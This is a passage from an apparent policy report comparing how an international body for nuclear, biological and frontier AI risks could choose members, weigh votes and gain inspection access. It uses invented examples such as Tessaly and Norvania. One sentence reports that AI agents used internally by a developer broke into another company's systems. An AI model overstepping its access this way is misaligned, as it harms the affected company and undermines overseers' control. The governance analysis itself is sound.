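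Both descriptions are partly right, because they concern different abilities. Companies can create frontier models, which most governments cannot do. Some governments can stop a company from training, selling or exporting a frontier model, but most cannot. Norvania, for instance, can fine Tessaly, but it makes no chips and has a small market, so it has little power over Tessaly's computers in Velland. The United States and China could do far more to their own developers. For a combined institution, the relevant holders in AI are therefore a handful of companies and the few governments that can stop them or cut off their chips.

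The table applies the four measures to all three domains. The dates matter, particularly for AI, and the biology entries would change under a different definition of danger.

| Measure | Nuclear | Life sciences | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of holders | 9 nuclear-armed states; 4 large commercial enrichers; a little over 400 power reactors | 2 approved smallpox stores; 51 operating level-4 laboratories (2023); thousands at level 3 | 5 to 10 developers (Belfield, 2024); unknown number of people with open-weight models |
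| Ownership | Governments own all weapons and most enrichment; many reactors have private owners | Governments run about 80% of level-4 laboratories (2021); level 3 is a mixture of public bodies, universities and companies | Private companies, subject to government orders and export controls |
| Host states | 9 for weapons; about 30 for power reactors | 27 with level-4 laboratories in operation, under construction or planned (2023); many more with level 3 | Mainly the United States and China; 5 states for the critical chip suppliers, with China building its own chain |
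| New holders | No new nuclear-armed state since 2006; a few companies entering enrichment | 10 more level-4 laboratories listed between 2021 and 2023 | New developers can approach the frontier in about two years; open-weight models trailed by about three months (2025) |

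## Choosing the members: states, laboratories or companies

Members of an international body can usually vote, and must pay dues and follow its rules, but its designers can separate these rights and duties. A company can pay and attend without voting, and governments can bind it to rules it had no part in making. Existing organisations provide five models of membership, though none has had to cover warheads, viruses and frontier AI at once.

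### States only

The IAEA admits only states. Under the IAEA Statute, every member has one vote in the General Conference, which meets once a year and approves the budget. The 35-seat Board of Governors does most of the governing. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", then adds the most advanced member from any of eight world regions not represented among the ten. The remaining seats are elected by regional quota. The Board decides most matters by simple majority and the budget by a two-thirds majority.

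*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the reserved seats to negotiations in 1955 and 1956. Belgium, then one of the main producers of nuclear raw material, thought producers were entitled to seats because the agency could not exist without them. India's delegate feared that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create a new colonial situation. Burma warned of a monopoly, and Denmark warned that countries would again be divided into unequal groups. Egypt thought that countries claiming superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it. A combined institution would face the same arguments, about chips instead of uranium.

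The compromise is worth copying in one respect, because the Statute sets a criterion instead of naming countries, which lets the Board change the list as technology spreads. The total number of seats is much harder to change. According to an IAEA information sheet, the General Conference approved an increase from 35 to 43 in 1999, but it takes effect only if two-thirds of members accept it, and too few have. The agency had 182 members in September 2026, as allAfrica's *Southern Africa* reports, and the newest, Timor-Leste, raised the threshold by one to 122. Mayhew also counts 12 members that belong to no regional group and therefore cannot sit on the Board.

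Limiting membership to states suits nuclear holders, most of which are governments or answer to one. Karsholm, the invented virus laboratory, and Tessaly, the invented AI developer, would have no standing of their own. Norvania would represent both, and its knowledge of AI would depend heavily on what Tessaly chose to tell it.

### Companies with a place or a vote

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which coordinates radio frequencies and telecommunications standards, admits companies but lets only states vote or amend its treaties. It has 194 member states and more than a thousand companies, universities and other organisations. A company needs its home government's approval to join. Company engineers and officials draft technical standards together in study groups, mostly by consensus.

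Each state chooses how many units of the ITU's budget to pay for, whatever its national income. At recent rates, a unit costs 318,000 Swiss francs a year. The largest contributors have paid for 30 units, or about 9.5 million francs, while the least developed countries may pay for a sixteenth of a unit, or just under 20,000 francs. A company that joins the standards sector as a full member pays at least 31,800 francs, so it can pay more than a member state without having a vote.

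A frontier developer would hardly notice such a fee, and Karsholm could afford the ITU's academic rate of about 4,000 francs. Nuclear suppliers could join on the same terms as developers. But companies attend the ITU because they want their equipment to work with everyone else's, and their only reason to help write rules that restrict them would be to soften those rules. Some may also attend on their government's behalf. Daugirdas, in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*, notes that China passed laws in 2018 to encourage private companies to join international standards bodies. By 2021 China held more than 30 percent of the leadership positions in the ITU's technical committees.

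The International Labour Organization (ILO) lets private groups vote alongside governments. Each of its 187 member states sends four delegates to the annual conference, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Delegates vote individually, so an employers' delegate can oppose his or her own government. The government nominates the private delegates, but must agree its choices with the country's most representative employers' and workers' organisations. A new convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast and binds only the states that ratify it.

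Private members with votes can block an organisation's work. In 2012, employer representatives at the ILO disputed whether one of its conventions protects the right to strike. They would not agree on a list of countries for the compliance committee to examine, so the committee examined none that year.

In a combined institution, one private delegate could represent laboratories and the other AI developers, though nuclear utilities would soon ask for a delegate too. The arrangement fits laboratories better than developers, because nearly every country has laboratories but very few have a frontier AI developer. If 180 countries each sent an AI industry delegate, almost all the delegates would come from firms that only use AI.

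### Shares and operators' clubs

Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide satellite communications network, tied ownership to use. Under its permanent agreements, in force from 1973, governments joined as parties and each named a telecommunications operator, public or private, to invest. Comsat, the American operator, had private shareholders. An operator's investment share matched its share of the traffic, with a minimum of 0.05 percent, and Intelsat recalculated the shares every year. Operators supplied capital in proportion to their investment shares, paid for the circuits they used and received a return on their capital.

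Operators voted by share on Intelsat's board, where none could cast more than 40 percent of the votes. Governments had one vote each in a separate assembly with limited powers. Comsat, the American operator, had started with 61 percent under interim rules of 1964, enough to block any important decision, but its share fell to roughly a quarter by the 1980s as other countries' traffic grew. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

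Intelsat sold a service and tied members' votes to their use of it, so the members with the most votes also had the strongest interest in making the satellites work. A combined institution could apply the same rule by measuring AI developers' shares in compute and enrichers' shares in separative work units. The heaviest users of compute would then have the most votes on how strict the inspectorate should be, although they would also have the most to lose from a strict one. Rosatom, with roughly two-fifths of the world's enrichment capacity, would have the largest say over enrichment. Laboratories have no sensible unit, since counting experiments would reward a laboratory for doing more of them.

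The Intelsat model would work better for a shared facility than for an inspectorate. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketches one candidate, a Frontier AI Collaborative in which governments and companies would jointly spread access to advanced systems.

In the fifth model, the operators form their own association. Nuclear power companies founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and practically every operator of commercial reactors now belongs, whether state-owned or private. Engineers from other companies visit each plant, typically every four years, and report confidentially to its managers. Managers may tell these engineers about problems they would hide from a regulator. But WANO cannot close a reactor, and Tokyo Electric Power was a member when reactors at its Fukushima plant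 melted down in 2011. WANO then widened its reviews to give more attention to severe accidents.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum for AI developers in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Members share safety research and information about threats but don't inspect one another, and by 2025 neither xAI nor any Chinese developer had joined. In the life sciences, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium also doesn't include every supplier, so a customer with bad intentions can look for one outside it.

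Nearly all reactor operators joined WANO, partly because a meltdown anywhere would hurt all of them. AI developers might come to see accidents the same way after a disaster, but for now each can also gain customers when a rival has an accident.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed keeping governments in charge while putting pressure on companies. An International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions, usually countries, and leave national regulators to deal with the firms. Two of the paper's twelve authors worked for Microsoft, one of the firms that would have been affected.

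The organisation would first agree minimum standards with regulators and industry. To meet them, a country might have to license large training runs, the firms that carry them out and the bigger data centres. Auditors would check the country's laws and its ability to enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. A small country without its own experts could ask the organisation to monitor its firms.

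An optional rule strengthens enforcement by making certification depend on enforcing the trade bans. Under most treaties, governments must choose to punish an offender, and each hopes another will do it. Under this rule, a government that spared an offender would risk losing its own certificate.

The method comes from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries supervise their airlines. It cannot ground an aircraft, but the United States does its own checks against the same standards. If a country fails them, the United States can stop that country's airlines from operating on its territory.

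Certification would affect Tessaly even though the company would never apply for a certificate. Norvania's maximum fine costs Tessaly far less than waiting for a licence, so auditors would probably refuse to certify Norvania. If certified countries buy $3 billion of Tessaly's services a year, the company has a reason to lobby for a tougher law. Training its AI in Velland would not help, because Velland has no certificate and the import ban covers AI anywhere in the supply chain.

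States remain the members of such a regime because only they can pass licensing laws and close their markets. Trager and colleagues give another reason for leaving firms to national regulators, which is that anyone who examines a frontier model closely may learn how to build one. Developers' home governments would not want foreign inspectors to gain that knowledge.

The scheme needs the support of large markets. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major countries could start it and use their trade rules to draw in the rest. The longer report acknowledges that the departure of one key market could set off a cascade of others. Software is also harder to stop at a border than an aircraft, and an import ban would do little to stop people from downloading an open-weight model for free. More awkwardly, it is hard to imagine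 auditors refusing a certificate to the United States or China.

Belfield suggested a narrower version in which countries without a certified system could not import advanced AI chips. Customs officers can at least find chips, but the ban would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of these chips, and its effect on China will shrink as Chinese production improves.

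Certifying countries could also work for biology, where auditing one national system costs far less than visiting 120 laboratories. But trade would be a weak incentive, because university laboratories mainly produce papers rather than goods. Instead, funders might have to withhold grants, and other laboratories might have to withhold pathogen samples.

### The argument over company seats

The best argument for admitting only states is their legal authority. A government can search a building, withdraw a licence or send someone to prison, and a company with a vote can do none of these to its competitors. Daugirdas adds that private actors take part in international bodies only while states allow it. She cites an estimate that the share of international organisations giving them some access rose from 56 percent in 1990 to more than 90 percent two decades later.

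She also describes cases where states took back control. In one, accountants' associations from ten countries founded a private board to write financial reporting standards, and by 2010 more than a hundred countries had adopted them. Criticism of the board grew with its influence, and it ended up under a monitoring board that states control.

Equality matters most to countries with no frontier developers. Company seats would mostly add to the already large influence of the United States and China. According to Daugirdas, developing countries made a similar complaint at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund in the early 2000s, where some non-governmental organisations, especially from rich countries, were said to have a stronger voice than many smaller member states.

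A supporter of company seats could answer that a government's authority to make rules is of little use if it doesn't understand what it is regulating. A government that first learns of a model's abilities from the developer's announcement cannot have already written a sensible rule about them. States are not very equal in practice either, as the IAEA's reserved seats show, and some delegations may already speak for their national companies.

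The case for giving companies seats is that developers know their models best, can act quickly and operate the machines. A developer can withdraw a model in an afternoon, whereas the IAEA's members have still not agreed, after 27 years, to add eight seats to its board. Companies might also obey rules more readily if they had helped to make them.

Companies can provide most of these benefits without having a vote. In 1989 Australia brought governments and chemical companies together in Canberra to discuss the draft Chemical Weapons Convention. Industry's advice helped shape the inspection rules, but companies have no vote in the OPCW. States can also move quickly by letting a technical committee update the details of a rule without amending the treaty. Trager and colleagues warn that private bodies often give up legitimacy to gain speed. Their example is ICANN, the non-profit that manages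 internet domain names, which has done its job well but is constantly criticised over who oversees it.

The argument from control is weaker than when Trager and colleagues wrote, because a US directive has since overridden Anthropic's control of two of its models.

Company seats would also work differently in different countries. Daugirdas writes that the Chinese government's 2021 crackdown wiped a trillion dollars off the value of the country's technology companies. After that, a Chinese developer is unlikely to vote against Beijing, but an American one might well vote against Washington. China could end up with several dependable votes while the United States publicly disagreed with its own companies.

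The ITU's arrangement, in which states vote and companies pay to take part in the technical work, therefore looks best for AI. It also needs national laws that require frontier developers to supply information even if they don't take part.

### A voice for thousands of laboratories

Five or ten AI developers could each send a representative to a meeting, but thousands of life-science laboratories could not. Employers in the ILO are far more numerous still, so national federations put forward their delegates and an international organisation coordinates them. Laboratories have no equivalent system, although several bodies could each do part of the job.

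National academies of science have the most prestige. About 150 of them belong to the InterAcademy Partnership, which in 2021 endorsed the Tianjin guidelines, ten principles for the responsible conduct of biological research. Academies would judge well whether an experiment is worth its risk. But many of their members are senior researchers who have not run a containment laboratory for years, and an academy cannot order a laboratory to stop work.

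Biosafety associations represent the people who check the air filters and train the staff. These people would be the first to know why a new rule was failing. An international federation already links the national associations. But their members work for the laboratories and would find it awkward to criticise their employers in front of foreign governments.

Research funders have more power because they can withdraw their money, but they have little influence over pharmaceutical companies or military laboratories. Giving them a seat would also revive an old dispute over the role of private bodies in international organizations. By 2012 the Gates Foundation gave the World Health Organization more than any member state except the United States, and Daugirdas notes that nearly all the money went to projects the foundation had chosen. Developing countries then led calls for rules on how the organization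 deals with private bodies.

Health ministries have legal authority and long experience of international meetings, but they seldom control all the relevant work. An agriculture ministry may be responsible for animal viruses, and the armed forces may run the most secretive laboratories.

Letting the laboratories elect someone would not solve the problem. If Norvania's 120 high-containment laboratories chose a representative, the five that run the riskiest experiments would have about 4 percent of the votes, and the three groups that do such work in ordinary buildings would have none. The laboratories would probably elect someone from a hospital tuberculosis laboratory who had promised to reduce paperwork.

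The vote should go to a national biosafety authority with power over public, private and military laboratories, or to the health ministry where no such authority exists. Biosafety associations should have an advisory seat because their knowledge rarely reaches ministers. Funders can help without a seat by writing the institution's standards into their grant conditions.

### Counting the votes

Suppose 180 countries join with one vote each, and two of them host most of the frontier AI developers. Those two have 1.1 percent of the votes. If both sit on a 35-seat board, they have 5.7 percent of the votes there. A simple majority on the board takes 18 votes, so the other members can easily outvote them. A two-thirds decision takes 24 votes if everyone votes, so 12 members can block it, and the two hosts would need ten allies to do so.

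Reserving 13 seats for the most advanced states, as the IAEA's Board does, still leaves the two hosts with only two votes. But the 13 together have 37 percent of the votes, slightly more than a third, so the 22 elected members cannot pass a budget unless at least two of the 13 join them. If only ten seats were reserved, the other 25 members could pass a budget alone, and the group would have no veto.

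The table extends the example to boards with private members. It assumes every member votes, both hosts have seats, and important decisions need two-thirds of the votes.

| Arrangement | Share of the two host states | Votes that block a decision | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of 180 states | 1.1% | 61 | The hosts with 59 allies |
| Board of 35 states | 5.7% | 12 | The hosts with 10 allies |
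| Same board, 13 seats reserved for advanced states | 5.7% | 12 | The 13 advanced states together |
| Board of 35 states and 8 developers | 4.7% | 15 | The hosts and all 8 developers, with 5 allies |
| ILO proportions: 28 governments, 14 laboratory and 14 company members | 3.6% | 19 | The companies with 5 allies, or laboratories and companies together |
| Board of 35 states and 8 developers, with a majority of developers also required | 4.7% | 15, or 4 developers | Any 4 developers |

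Under the ILO's proportions, laboratories and companies have half the votes between them, so by voting together they could force a tie and block a measure that needs only a simple majority. The arrangement in the last row is the most dangerous. Trager and colleagues describe the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and divides its assembly into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power. Equal chambers can prevent one interest from dominating, but if the rules required every chamber to consent, four companies could stop a measure that all 180 governments supported.

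Voting by share, as Intelsat did, could give a single country a veto. Suppose one host country has 60 percent of the world's frontier compute and another has 25 percent. The first can block any decision that needs a two-thirds majority, and the two together can pass one. Intelsat's cap of 40 percent would leave the larger host's veto intact, so a designer would have to set the cap at a third or less to remove it.

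Consensus would avoid these calculations by giving every member a veto. *International AI Institutions* lists the choice between consensus and simple majority among the open questions for any AI body. Trager and colleagues observe that consensus tends to favour powerful states in practice, presumably because small countries find it harder to hold out alone.

All these percentages understate the hosts' power, because either can refuse to join. Getting them to join requires reserving seats for them, which other members may resent for decades. One proposal in an IAEA paper would have abolished the seats for the globally most advanced states and shared them among the eight regions, but the Statute still has those seats. For AI, it would be reasonable to promise the hosts board seats under a criterion like the IAEA's, but to choose numbers that give no single country or industry a veto.

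### How a membership rule goes wrong

A bad choice of members would probably become clear early, because important holders of the technology would stay away. The Soviet Union refused to join Intelsat, where its small share of international traffic would have given it few votes, and in 1971 it founded a rival, Intersputnik, with its allies. Two satellite networks could coexist without much harm, but separate AI bodies for American and Chinese developers would leave each side guessing about the other's most dangerous work.

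The number of members is a poor measure of how much the institution covers. If 150 countries have joined but host only 20 percent of the world's frontier compute, another 20 countries with little compute will make little difference. Every year, the institution should publish the share of the world's frontier compute, enrichment capacity and biosafety level-4 laboratories located in member countries.

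An institution might attract the right countries and still have members that lack authority over the facilities it is meant to govern. A health ministry might sign for an army laboratory it doesn't control, or Norvania might promise to control computers that Tessaly keeps in Velland. Before admitting a member, the institution could ask it to name the official who can close its most dangerous facility within a day, and the law that grants that power. If a committee would have to meet first, the membership would have little practical effect.

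Countries without the capability may also see no reason to join. Ho and colleagues name attracting participants as a main challenge for an AI standards body. The IAEA attracts them with practical help. Angola has no nuclear power station, but it joined in 1999 and won a seat on the Board in September 2026. According to allAfrica, its ambassador praised the agency's help with health, farming and cancer treatment. A combined institution would need to offer something comparable, such as vaccines, access to useful AI models or training for regulators, to make membership worth the annual fees and paperwork.

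Leaving out countries that have cheap electricity but no AI companies of their own would be a mistake, even if it saved money. Such a country may seem irrelevant when governments negotiate the treaty, but a few years later it may be in the same position as Velland, which has 70 percent of Tessaly's compute.

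## Choosing whom to inspect and securing access

A government that joins the combined institution promises to admit inspectors, but it often doesn't run the site they want to inspect. Before inspectors can enter, the site has to be on a list, the government has to receive notice, and the site's manager has to let them in. The manager will usually want to hide something, often for good reasons. If the manager refuses entry, it matters whether a government must answer for the refusal or only a company.

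### Nuclear sites

A country without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Under it, the government declares all nuclear material in the country and every facility that handles it, including those of private utilities. The IAEA notifies the government before a visit. The notice is normally a week for an ordinary power reactor and can be 24 hours for stores of plutonium or more highly enriched uranium. Government officials may accompany the inspectors as long as they don't delay them. If a plant's manager refuses to let the inspectors in, the government answers to the IAEA's Board.

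A government can also object to individual inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors. Its agreement with the agency gave it that right, but the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, protested that using it this way seriously weakened his team.

By the end of 2024, according to the IAEA, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements had also brought into force an additional protocol, which lets inspectors go beyond the declared facilities. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* gives the notice period for these extra visits as 24 hours, or two hours in some cases, and reports 183 such visits in 2018. The host may insist on *managed access*, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the inspectors' question. For example, a manager might cover a control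 panel, but the inspectors must still be able to answer their question.

The nuclear-armed states have much looser arrangements. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China offer civilian facilities for inspection, and the agency selects some of them. India, Israel and Pakistan accept inspection only of particular sites and materials, and North Korea has admitted no inspectors since 2009. If a combined institution extended these terms to AI, its inspection rights would be weakest in the United States and China, where nearly all the frontier developers are.

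In 2024 the agency's staff carried out more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 sites. In 2023 they spent over 14,000 days at a similar number of sites, or about 11 days per site, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 verifications for 2025. The agency also had almost 1,400 surveillance cameras in place that year, and its staff checked more than 24,000 seals.

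Sites differ widely from the average of 11 days. IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains how the staff distribute their effort. For each country, they work out the routes by which it could obtain material for a bomb, such as diverting declared uranium or building a secret plant, and estimate how long each would take. They check short routes most often and most intensively, especially those that take two years or less and involve the most sensitive material. By mid-2025 the staff had applied the latest version of this method to 45 countries, and the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of them.

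This is a better model for the other two domains than a fixed number of visits per building, but it depends on knowing roughly how long each step towards a weapon takes. Nuclear engineers can estimate this from decades of experience, but biologists and AI researchers would have to guess.

### How Iran ended access

On 13 June 2025 Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States bombed three of them nine days later. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that the agency stopped inspections as soon as the attacks began and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

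Some inspectors returned that autumn. In September, Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, met in Cairo and agreed on procedures for visits. According to IAEA (2025), Iran then gave access to almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran. Inspectors did not get into the bombed ones. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and stopped the remaining visits until June, when inspectors spent three days at the Bushehr nuclear power station.

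Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, but Bushehr was the only one the IAEA had managed to inspect in the months before its June report. The agency did not know the exact location of one declared enrichment plant or what had happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which might be enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Grossi told the Board that inspectors had lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record that lets them account for material between visits (IAEA, 2026). If they return, they will have to reconstruct that record.

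In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, for the first time in 20 years according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, but this did not get the inspectors in. On 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions were met. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) also reports that he thought an inspection's real purpose was probably to assess how well American weapons had worked.

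Iran has ended most access without leaving the treaty, and it still claims to be complying. In a note to the Board, published by the Iranian news site Tabnak as *توضیح تفصیلی رضا نجفی درباره اجرای پادمان در ایران*, Iran argues that the safeguards agreement contains no provisions for wartime. This defence is weak, because the lack of such provisions does not exempt Iran from the agreement. Gharibabadi's suspicion is harder to dismiss, because an accurate report on a damaged plant would help anyone who wanted to bomb it again.

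No treaty can force a government at war to admit inspectors, but members of a combined institution could agree beforehand how long a government may delay a visit to a damaged site, who guarantees the inspectors' safety and what the government must report in the meantime. Members could also promise not to attack declared sites. India and Pakistan made such a promise about their nuclear facilities in 1988, and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. Without such a promise, some governments may hesitate to give an international body the addresses of their data centres and biodefence laboratories.

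### The biological inspections that never began

Governments came closest to inspecting biological sites in 2001. Negotiators in Geneva had been working on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention since 1995, and in March 2001 their chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, circulated a complete draft of about 200 pages.

Under the draft, governments would have declared their biodefence facilities, maximum-containment laboratories and vaccine plants, along with some level-3 laboratories and other sites that worked with listed pathogens. A hospital laboratory that only diagnosed tuberculosis would probably not have been listed. A new organisation would have picked declared sites at random and, with two weeks' notice, sent up to four people for two days. The host government would have decided how much they saw. A member that suspected a serious violation could have asked for a more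 intrusive investigation, but investigating a laboratory or factory would have required a majority on the executive council.

Several governments had already tried such visits. Canada and the Netherlands jointly inspected a large vaccine plant in the early 1990s, and Britain and Brazil later held a joint practice visit. Australia, Austria and a group of Nordic countries also ran trials. The organisers generally found that visitors could check a declaration without learning commercial secrets, but the hosts had volunteered and presumably had no weapons programme to hide.

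On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft and did not believe further changes would make it acceptable. His government's main objection was that the visits would not catch violators. The same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon, and a country with a secret programme could clean up a declared site or work somewhere else. A clean report might create false confidence. The United States also feared that visits might expose the secrets of its companies and its biodefence programme, which foreign governments could use to find gaps in American defences.

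Supporters of the draft replied that random visits were meant to test declarations rather than to find weapons. A government with something to hide would have to lie about a site that inspectors might visit, or use an undeclared site that would be very awkward to explain if discovered. Some also complained that the United States had helped weaken the inspection rules during the talks and was now criticising the draft as weak.

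PhRMA, the main American drug-industry association, was willing to accept an investigation of a specific suspicion but not routine visits. Its members worried that an inspector might learn about a valuable strain or production process, and that the public would associate any inspected company with germ warfare. Supporters of routine visits usually replied that drug factories already admitted safety inspectors, who saw far more than the draft allowed. But companies admit those inspectors because they cannot sell medicines otherwise, and the inspectors work for regulators the companies know. A team from several foreign governments would have been less welcome.

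The American argument about detection was the stronger of the two, although it was a better reason to make modest claims for the visits than to have no visits. The argument about biodefence secrets looked different a few weeks later, when the *New York Times* reported in September 2001 that US agencies had secretly built a small germ-production plant and planned work on a more potent strain of anthrax, all for defensive purposes. Officials considered the projects legal. Declarations and visits would have made such projects much harder to keep secret, and whether that was an advantage or a defect of the draft depended on how far one trusted the American government.

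The talks collapsed that year. Outside teams still usually need an invitation to enter a biological laboratory. In early 2021, the World Health Organization sent experts to China to study the origins of Covid-19. They spent a few hours at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and Chinese officials did not give them all the raw data they wanted on early patients.

Verification returned to the agenda in December 2022, when members of the Biological Weapons Convention created a working group to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty. EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference* reproduces a US government statement that lists compliance and verification among the group's subjects. In December 2024 the group nearly agreed on a package of measures but did not reach consensus. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his government would lead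 an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. As of late 2026, the group does not appear to have agreed on any form of inspection. The next review conference is due by the end of 2027, and a single government could block an agreement there too.

### Inspectors in private chemical plants

Chemical companies had worries similar to those of the drug companies, but they have admitted international inspectors since 1997. A company tells its national authority what it makes, and the authority declares the plant to the OPCW. Roughly 5,000 industrial sites are open to inspection, and in a normal year the OPCW visits 241.

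How the OPCW selects plants for inspection depends on the chemicals they handle. Inspectors return fairly often to plants that handle the more dangerous ingredients of chemical weapons, and they judge the risk at each one. From the thousands of plants that make common industrial chemicals, the OPCW selects at random, with weights that spread the visits geographically and favour more relevant plants. The treaty limits visits to these plants in any one country each year to three plus 5 percent of the country's declared sites, with a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such plants can receive up to eight visits a year, and one with 400 can receive up to 20.

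An ordinary chemical plant gets five days' notice of an OPCW inspection, which lasts no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. National officials meet and escort the inspectors. Managers explain what the plant makes, show the inspectors around and produce some records, but they can protect recipes, customers' names and equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. The inspectors must keep what they learn confidential. If an American company refuses entry, the US government can ask a judge for a warrant. The company can argue its case in court, but the United States is still obliged to let the OPCW inspect.

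Companies helped write these rules and obtained limits on the length of visits, thresholds that exempted small producers, and strict confidentiality requirements. They also had a commercial reason to support the treaty, because it restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. The American chemical manufacturers' association estimated that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out, and it lobbied the Senate to ratify.

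The 2001 biological draft gave drug companies no comparable incentive. In some cases their secrets were also easier to steal than a refinery's, since a visitor could carry out a few cells from a production strain, and those might be valuable. A new agreement on biological inspections would have a better chance if companies in member countries gained something from it, such as easier trade in vaccines or regulated pathogens. The companies would need to join the negotiations early enough to ask for such benefits.

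The chemical system also has weaknesses. A plant making common chemicals may wait 20 years or more for an inspection. The treaty lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of almost any place in another member's territory, and only a three-quarters majority of the Executive Council can stop it. No member has ever demanded one. Governments may fear a retaliatory demand or the embarrassment of finding nothing, and using the power will seem more hostile the longer it goes unused.

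### Developers, data centres and chip factories

A combined institution could send its AI inspectors to developers, to the data centres that run their models or to the factories that make the chips. Developers are the most informative, because their staff know which models they are training and what has gone wrong. Inspectors would learn very little from walking round an office, so they need accounts on the company's systems and permission to question employees. The same files may contain both evidence of danger and secrets worth billions of dollars. A dishonest developer could also keep a project off the systems it shows inspectors.

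Data centres are harder to hide because the largest use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could check whether the declared buildings exist and who rents them. The owner is often a cloud company that has promised its customers privacy. It may know that Tessaly Systems rented 50,000 chips in March, but not what Tessaly did with them. Velland, which hosts most of Tessaly's compute, does not have to admit inspectors.

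Chip makers know how many chips they made and who bought them, so their records could reveal a data centre that nobody had declared. They cannot know what a chip does after the sale. Asking for their sales records makes more sense than asking to visit their factories, because their production methods are extremely valuable and mostly irrelevant to the inspectors.

Many of those records are in Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state, so it probably could not join as an ordinary member. The IAEA nevertheless applies safeguards there, and adds "Taiwan, China" in a footnote to its count of 191 states with safeguards agreements. A combined institution would need a similar arrangement, though China might demand political concessions for agreeing to it.

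Inspectors should spend most of their time on developers, because only developers can explain what a model can do. Data on chip sales and occasional visits to data centres would help inspectors check whether a developer had declared all its large projects.

### Access to AI companies by law and by contract

The European Commission has a legal right to examine frontier models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. If the documents it demands are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk at European level, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require the company to give access through its software interface or hand over source code. The Commission must protect trade secrets, but a company cannot refuse access simply because it has them.

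A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Tessaly had an annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, thirty times Norvania's.

The European powers have two limits. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models give the Commission access to the model but no explicit right to search a developer's offices. The rules also depend mainly on a company putting its model on the European market, so a developer that used a new model only internally might argue that they did not apply. The second limit matters because Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how agents that OpenAI was using internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

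In the United States, Illinois has passed a law requiring audits of frontier AI developers. An audit can go deeper than a questionnaire, but auditors normally enter under a contract with the company, so the law has to specify what the company must show them. Illinois cannot join a treaty or promise access to foreign inspectors. The federal government would have to do that. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

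The federal government has mostly relied on promises. At the White House in September 2026, the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, among other things. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) points out that this work has no uniform rules, which leaves evaluators in a weak position when negotiating with companies.

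Earlier that month, OpenAI and Anthropic had made a more ambitious promise to host "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the first such arrangement. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, received Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing what they cover.

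Anthropic gives other evaluators fewer rights. It plans three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in that tier by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter in one of the company's risk reports.

Publication was the hardest matter to settle. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, although Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. The companies feared that an evaluator might take secrets to a competitor, so they discussed having employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. An international inspectorate could probably accept the observers, much as nuclear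 inspectors accept government escorts. Barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once would be expensive, because the inspectorate would need a separate team for every developer.

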